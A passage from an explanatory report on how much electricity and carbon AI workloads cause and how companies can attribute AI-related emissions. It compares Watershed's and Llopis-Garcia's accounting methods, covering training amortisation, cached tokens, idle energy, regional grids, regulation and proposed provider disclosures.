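All five energy figures cover the whole data centre, though the one for video also includes a share of the energy used for training. None of the amounts is realistic for 2025. Four billion clips a day is about 200 times the number implied by Coignion and colleagues' estimate. The figure of 137 million people is about one in seven of OpenAI's users, few of whom can have worked as intensively as Hausfather.

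Mixtures of these uses are another matter. Two billion clips a day and 68 million heavy agent users would also come to 151 TWh, and so would endless other combinations. The total supplies one equation:

**total = sum of (number of each use × energy per use) + research and training**

The energy per use here includes idle time. Every use adds an unknown number to the right-hand side, and the energy per use is uncertain too. With Hausfather's range of 0.4 to 2.2 MWh per user a year, the estimate of 137 million users could be between 70 and 380 million. If his estimate of the energy per user were too low by the factor of six in Anthropic's accounts, 24 million users would be enough to account for the same total.

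Narrowing down the possible mixtures of uses requires counts of each use, and a more accurate total would not help much. A 20% change in the 155 TWh total would be 31 TWh, more than eight times the whole estimate for chat, but just as many mixtures could add up to the new total.

Even good counts would go out of date quickly. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a use that took 50 TWh one year would take 5 TWh the next if people did the same amount of it.

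### Chats, tokens and dollars

According to the IEA, there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI. It reports only that the main providers' active users tripled from a year earlier and their revenue grew fivefold. Several companies publish partial data. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use and Anthropic's Economic Index sort conversations by topic or task. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, counts tokens.

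The same activity can have very different shares of conversations, tokens and energy. The example below uses 1,000 invented requests. It counts 1,000 tokens for a chat and 2.9 million for an agent prompt, which is Hausfather's average. The energy figures are 0.3 Wh for a chat, 3.4 Wh for an image, 100 Wh for a video clip and 150 Wh for an agent prompt.

| Use | Requests | Share of requests | Share of text tokens | Share of energy |
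|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 970 | 97% | 4% | 16% |
| Images | 20 | 2% | About 0% | 4% |
| Agent prompts | 9 | 0.9% | 96% | 75% |
| Video clips | 1 | 0.1% | About 0% | 6% |

Surveying conversations would make agents look negligible here, although they use three-quarters of the electricity. Counting tokens would exaggerate their share, because most of an agent's tokens are cache reads. It would also leave out images and video made by diffusion models.

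Energy use depends on the kind of token as well as the number. If Google's tokens used as much energy as Couch assumed for Claude's, a year at Google's May 2026 rate of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would take about 1.5 TWh if all the tokens were cache reads and 75 TWh if all were output. Couch's figures may not suit Google's models and chips, but even if they do, the 50-fold range is too wide to settle what share of the total Google's tokens account for.

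The people in each data set are not typical either. Developers who choose models through OpenRouter probably write more code than the average ChatGPT user. Neither source covers recommendation systems or training, so even perfect data on conversations and tokens would account for only part of the 155 TWh.

Spending covers more activity, including research, than either of the other two measures, but price and energy use match poorly across models. Spending also changes quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on cloud computing in all of 2025.

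For a useful breakdown, companies would need to report how much electricity each kind of work uses, rather than how much activity it involves. Google could extend its method for Gemini to training, video and recommendation. This would give the split directly for its own services, but not for the chips it rents to others.

### A carbon estimate for AI

The IEA gives a carbon figure for all data centres but not for AI alone. It expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of global power sector emissions. This implies current emissions of about 175 million tonnes, or 360 g per kWh for 485 TWh of electricity.

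Applying this average to AI-focused data centres gives

**155 TWh × 360 g/kWh = 56 million tonnes a year**

The calculation assumes that AI-focused data centres run on the same mix of electricity as all the others, which may not be true. Guidi and colleagues estimated a carbon intensity of 561 g per kWh for very large US data centres. Using that figure would raise the result to 87 million tonnes.

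The figure of 56 million tonnes also covers only electricity. If hardware and direct emissions made up a tenth of the total footprint, as they do for Google's median prompt by the location-based method, they would add about 6 million tonnes. A market-based total would probably be lower.

The projection to 2035 also depends on cleaner electricity. In its 2025 forecast, the IEA expected data centres to use about 1,200 TWh in 2035, roughly two and a half times the 2025 figure. To keep emissions from more than doubling, each kilowatt-hour would have to emit about a fifth less. Gas generators built on site would make that reduction harder to achieve. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of them to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

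Dividing the 56 million tonnes among uses would be harder than dividing the electricity, because it would also require knowing where each kind of work runs. Berget AI estimates that the same request causes eight times as many emissions in Texas as in Sweden. If a company used equal amounts of electricity to train its models in Sweden and to answer requests in Texas, answering requests would cause almost 90% of its emissions from electricity.

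## A company's AI purchases: sharing out energy, training and carbon

A company that buys AI services can see from its bill what it spent, and often how many tokens it used, but only the provider can meter the electricity. Companies that follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol still have to estimate the emissions, because purchased services belong in Scope 3, the part of a company's footprint that comes from its suppliers and customers.

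Two methods published in 2026 try to fill the gap. Watershed, a carbon management software firm, set out one in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. The firm's clients include Walmart and Dollar Tree, according to Trellis' *New suggested way to estimate AI emissions*. The other method is by Llopis-Garcia of SOMA AI in Barcelona, which also works in carbon accounting. Both firms have a commercial interest in companies measuring their AI emissions, though the totals in their examples are fairly small.

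### One $100,000 bill, counted three ways

Watershed's example is an invented financial company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading language model for its staff and a customer chatbot. The company sends the model 13.2 billion input tokens and receives 4.4 billion output tokens.

| Method | What it starts from | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | The invoice | 13.4 t CO₂e | No separate figure |
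| Tokens | Token counts and region | 5.4 t | 3.7 t |
| Provider data | Google's figures for Gemini | 4.5 t | 3.2 t |

The spending method multiplies $100,000 by 0.134 kg of CO₂e per dollar, the average for data processing and hosting in the United States. That average includes cheap services such as web hosting, which use more energy per dollar than a premium AI model. A company that negotiated a 50% discount would halve its estimated emissions without changing its computing.

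The token method assumes 0.32 Wh per thousand input tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens, which gives 8,448 kWh. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.45 raises this to about 12,250 kWh. On the eastern US grid, at 282 g per kWh, that electricity causes 3.5 tonnes of emissions. Hardware adds about 0.2 tonnes and training 1.8 tonnes. The market-based version halves the grid figure, assuming the provider has contracted clean power for half its use.

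The provider method uses Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per median prompt as a stand-in for the real supplier's. The published totals are consistent with dividing the 17.6 billion tokens into prompts of 500 tokens each, which again gives 8,448 kWh. The two results match because Watershed derived its energy per token from the same Google figure.

The fall from 5.4 to 4.5 tonnes therefore comes mostly from overhead. Google's 0.24 Wh already includes cooling and power conversion, so multiplying it by PUE counts them twice. Llopis-Garcia raises this objection to Watershed's default values. Neither method can be used to confirm the other, and neither measures the company's actual model, whose prices resemble those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

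A fourth method, in Bistline's *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, puts the same company's emissions much higher, at 54 tonnes. It takes its energy figures from a common benchmark that processes one request at a time.

### Fifty developers with coding agents

In Llopis-Garcia's example, fifty developers who use coding agents heavily cause an estimated 2.1 tonnes of CO₂e a year with a mid-sized model and 8.3 tonnes with one from the largest class.

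He had no usage records, so he estimated token use from Anthropic's statement that Claude Code costs companies $150 to $250 per developer per month. At the prices of a mid-tier model, that buys about 361 million tokens a month per developer, or 216 billion a year for all fifty. He assumes that each model call contains 85,000 tokens, of which 400 are output, and that 91% of the input comes from the cache.

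The energy per token comes from chip measurements of open models. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so Llopis-Garcia uses the price tier to choose a class.

| What changes | Mid-sized model | Largest class |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, world-average grid | 2.1 t | 8.3 t |
| Spending of $150 or $250 per developer | 1.6–2.6 t | 6.2–10.3 t |
| Low or high energy for input and cached tokens | 1.4–3.0 t | 5.5–11.4 t |
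| Higher server, idle and cooling overheads | 3.1 t | 11.8 t |
| Virginia grid | 1.6 t | 6.3 t |
| All model development, not only final training runs | 3.4 t | 12.7 t |

The 8.3-tonne estimate combines a large model's energy use per token with the number of tokens the developers' money would buy from a cheaper model. At top-tier prices, the same money would buy only 60% as many tokens, and the estimate would fall to about 5 tonnes.

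The estimate of 2.1 tonnes may be too low because Llopis-Garcia uses the most efficient server settings that still deliver 20 tokens a second to each user. Averaging all the settings that meet this limit would raise the estimate to about 4.9 tonnes. He has not tested the method against metered energy from a commercial service.

His two estimates come to about 14 and 50 Wh of data centre electricity per million tokens. The second is close to the 53 Wh that Hausfather estimated for his own agent use from different assumptions.

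Watershed's methods give much higher results for the same developers. Its spending method would count their $120,000 as 16 tonnes. Its default energy and training figures per token would give about 62 tonnes on the same world-average grid, about four times as much. For the financial company, by contrast, the spending method gave the highest of the three results.

Cached text is the main reason for the reversal. Watershed recommends treating cached tokens separately where a provider reports them, but it gives no default value for their energy use. Counting them as fresh input makes an agent's long conversations appear to use far more energy than they do.

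### Training spread over an unknown number of tokens

Both methods divide the emissions from training among all the tokens that the model will ever process:

**training emissions per token = emissions from training ÷ lifetime tokens**

Watershed assumes 10,000 tonnes for training, based on a figure Meta published for one of its Llama models, and 100 trillion lifetime tokens. No developer of a leading model publishes its lifetime token count. The table shows how the location-based token estimate for the financial company changes with that count.

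| Lifetime tokens | Training | Everything else | Total | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 17.6 t | 3.7 t | 21.3 t | 83% |
| 100 trillion | 1.8 t | 3.7 t | 5.4 t | 32% |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.2 t | 3.7 t | 3.8 t | 5% |

Watershed's headline range for training, 32% to 56% of the footprint, leaves out this uncertainty. Watershed holds training at 1.8 tonnes, so its share rises only because cleaner electricity and lower overhead shrink the rest of the footprint.

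Llopis-Garcia divides training emissions by a larger number of tokens than Watershed does. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its GPT-5-Codex model had processed over 40 trillion tokens in three weeks, and at that rate it would process 695 trillion in a year. For a mid-sized model, his training emissions per token are 1/34 of Watershed's, because of the larger token count and because he assumes lower total training emissions. He warns that the rate comes from the launch of an unusually popular product, and that he combines OpenAI's token count with Meta's training emissions.

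The higher counts look more realistic for popular models, because Google's models together process about three times the table's highest count in a month. A little-used model could fall far below 100 trillion.

Llopis-Garcia's training figure covers only the final runs, so he reports all development on a separate line. In his central case, development uses 1.5 times as much energy as answering requests, with a range of 0.67 to 2.5 times.

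A small model trained on a larger model's outputs also benefits from the larger model's training. Watershed would count the computing that produced those outputs towards the small model's footprint, but leave the larger model's training in the larger model's own footprint. Carbon accountants treat recycled aluminium similarly, counting the energy for reprocessing the metal towards the recycled product and the original smelter's emissions towards the first product.

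Any such division of training emissions is provisional until the developer retires the model. If customers stop using it after six months, each token's share will be larger than originally expected.

### Idle machines and shared batches

Llopis-Garcia estimates the extra energy from idle machines as

**idle factor = 1 + p × (1 − U) / U**

U is the share of time the machines are busy, and p is the power of an idle chip as a fraction of its power at work. No provider publishes p, but if it is 0.3, the factor is 1.10 when machines are busy 75% of the time, which is the value he takes from Google. The factor rises to 1.20 at 60% and 1.90 at 25%.

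Sharing out idle energy in proportion to tokens is simple but may not be fair. If most customers work during the day, the provider buys enough machines for the afternoon peak. A customer who runs jobs overnight would get the same share of idle energy per token, even though those jobs require no extra machines. Energy is easier to assign to customers who reserve chips, because Llopis-Garcia counts every hour in their contract, used or not.

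Batching creates a similar problem within a single server. In an invented example, a server uses 4.1 kWh an hour when switched on, plus 0.1 kWh for each active user, and has room for ten users.

| Users | Servers | Total per hour | Average per user | Added by the newest user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.2 kWh | 4.2 kWh | 4.2 kWh |
| 10 | 1 | 5.1 kWh | 0.51 kWh | 0.1 kWh |
| 11 | 2 | 9.3 kWh | 0.85 kWh | 4.2 kWh |

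Average attribution divides the total equally among users. Marginal attribution assigns each user the electricity that their arrival added. If each of the ten users on the first server were assigned the tenth user's marginal 0.1 kWh, 4.1 kWh would remain unassigned. The eleventh user adds 42 times as much electricity as the tenth for the same work.

Corporate inventories use averages so that customers' shares can add up to the provider's total. Someone deciding whether to start a new project needs the marginal figure, which measures what the decision would change. The two figures converge for large, lasting increases in demand. A hundred more users would fill ten more servers and add 51 kWh an hour, or 0.51 kWh per user, the same as the average on a full server.

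### Who pays for cached text

Llopis-Garcia assigns a fresh input token 30% of the energy of an output token, and a cached input token 5%. A cache read therefore uses a sixth (about 17%) of the energy assigned to a fresh input token, which is within the 1% to 25% range that Hausfather tried. Nobody has published a measurement of a cache read's energy, so Llopis-Garcia tests values from 2% to 10%.

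The choice matters a great deal for agents. Without any reduction for cached text, the fifty developers' 2.1 tonnes would become about 6.5 tonnes.

Caching also makes the energy attributed to a request depend on earlier requests. If 100 calls use the same 10,000-token instructions, the first call processes them and the other 99 read them from the cache. Under Llopis-Garcia's weights, the first call is assigned six times as much energy for the instructions as each later call, although all 100 use the result equally. Averaging over the session removes the difference, but a provider that reuses text across customers would need a rule for dividing the first call's energy among them.

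### Why tokens do not work for images and video

A per-token figure cannot cover images and video from diffusion models, because the only text to count is the prompt.

Watershed's example uses an average of 0.48 Wh per thousand tokens. At that rate, a 15-token request for a video clip would count as 0.007 Wh. The high-resolution clip from the large Wan model used about 450 Wh of data centre electricity, more than 60,000 times as much. Even an image model that generates tokens could use a different amount of energy per token than a text model.

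Llopis-Garcia leaves out images, audio and video because the benchmark protocol he relies on has no measurements for them. A workable unit would need to include the model, resolution and number of steps for an image, and also the number of frames for video.

### The same work on different electricity

The table shows the emissions from the financial company's 8,448 kWh under several electricity supplies. The grid figures come from Llopis-Garcia and include emissions from producing and transporting fuel, so Virginia's is higher than the 282 g in Watershed's example. The contract row assumes that half the electricity is zero-carbon.

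| Electricity supply | Intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, grid average | 38 g/kWh | 0.3 t |
| Virginia, half covered by contracts | 152 g/kWh | 1.3 t |
| Virginia, grid average | 304 g/kWh | 2.6 t |
| Singapore, grid average | 501 g/kWh | 4.2 t |
| On-site gas generators | 640 g/kWh | 5.4 t |

The same computing causes 17 times as many emissions when it runs on electricity from gas as when it runs in Sweden. Customers who use a model through a cloud company can usually see which region it runs in, and sometimes choose it, but those who buy directly from the model's developer often can't do either.

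Clean power contracts can change the reported figure even more. Meta puts the training emissions of Llama 3.3 at 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. A provider could also assign all its clean power to one product, which would then appear carbon-free even if no new wind or solar farm had been built. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* therefore recommends that providers divide contracted power among products in proportion to their electricity use and publish the rule they follow.

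Emissions from on-site generators are harder to account for because regional grid averages exclude them and no convention exists for assigning them to customers. About 30% of planned US data centre capacity includes on-site generators, and nearly three-quarters of that generation is gas-fired.

The distinction between average and marginal emissions also applies to building power stations. If growing demand in Virginia leads a utility to build a gas plant, the added emissions per kWh may be well above the grid average. Watershed allows companies to report this long-run marginal rate as an additional figure, but estimating it requires a forecast of what utilities would otherwise have built, and experts dispute the methods.

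### What the law and cloud dashboards show

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give energy documentation to regulators, but not to customers. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless regulators class the model as a systemic risk. In April 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on measuring AI's energy use and emissions, including a possible label for models.

Revised EU reporting standards apply from the 2027 financial year to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Where applicable, these companies must report emissions from the cloud computing and data centre services they buy as a separate part of their emissions from purchased goods and services. That figure would include ordinary storage and hosting as well as AI, so it would not show AI's share.

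California's SB 253 requires US companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions every year, according to Ropes & Gray's *Sixty days and counting until California corporate GHG emissions disclosures due*. The state's regulator moved to defer the first deadline from August to November 2026, according to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*. The first reports cover only a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys. Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its emissions as of August. A company total would be useful, but it would not separate the emissions of training from those of inference, or those of chat from those of code.

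The large cloud companies provide dashboards that estimate customers' emissions. Amazon's lists computing, storage and content delivery separately and puts everything else under "Other". Google's shows Vertex AI, its platform for running models, and the Gemini API as separate products. Microsoft's newer tool estimates emissions for individual cloud resources. As of October 2026, none of the three breaks down AI use by model, according to Llopis-Garcia.

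### The case for secrecy, and what to publish

Providers have a reasonable case for keeping some of this information private. Batch sizes, chip use and lifetime token counts would help competitors work out a provider's costs and sales. Energy per token would also help them, because a rival that knew how much power each chip draws could estimate how many tokens it produces.

Watershed replies that customers need only ratios. A provider could publish training emissions per million tokens without revealing either total. It could also average energy use over a quarter, which would hide short-term changes in demand and efficiency. Watershed adds that disclosure would often help providers, because outside estimates tend to be too high. But a provider whose models use more energy than the default figures has an incentive not to disclose.

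Most of the disclosures below appear on Watershed's or Llopis-Garcia's list. The entries for images, video and idle machines cover things that a per-token figure leaves out.

| Disclosure | What it would replace |
|---|---|
| Energy per million tokens for each model, with fresh input, cached input and output listed separately | Google's median prompt, price tiers and guesses about cache reads |
| Energy per image or clip, by model, resolution, steps and frames | Spending estimates for image and video services |
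| Token counts by model on every bill, including subscriptions | Assumed messages per employee and tokens per message |
| Region and share of on-site generation | National or world-average grid figures |
| Share of contracted clean power and the rule for dividing it | Assumed contract coverage |
| Training emissions per million tokens | Guesses about lifetime use |
| Idle energy and the rule for dividing it | Google's 10% applied to every provider |

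A provider can count the tokens a coding agent used, but it may not know whether the agent was repairing a website or analysing climate data. A company that wants to know its footprint by use therefore has to label each project itself before the bill arrives, for example by giving each one its own account key.
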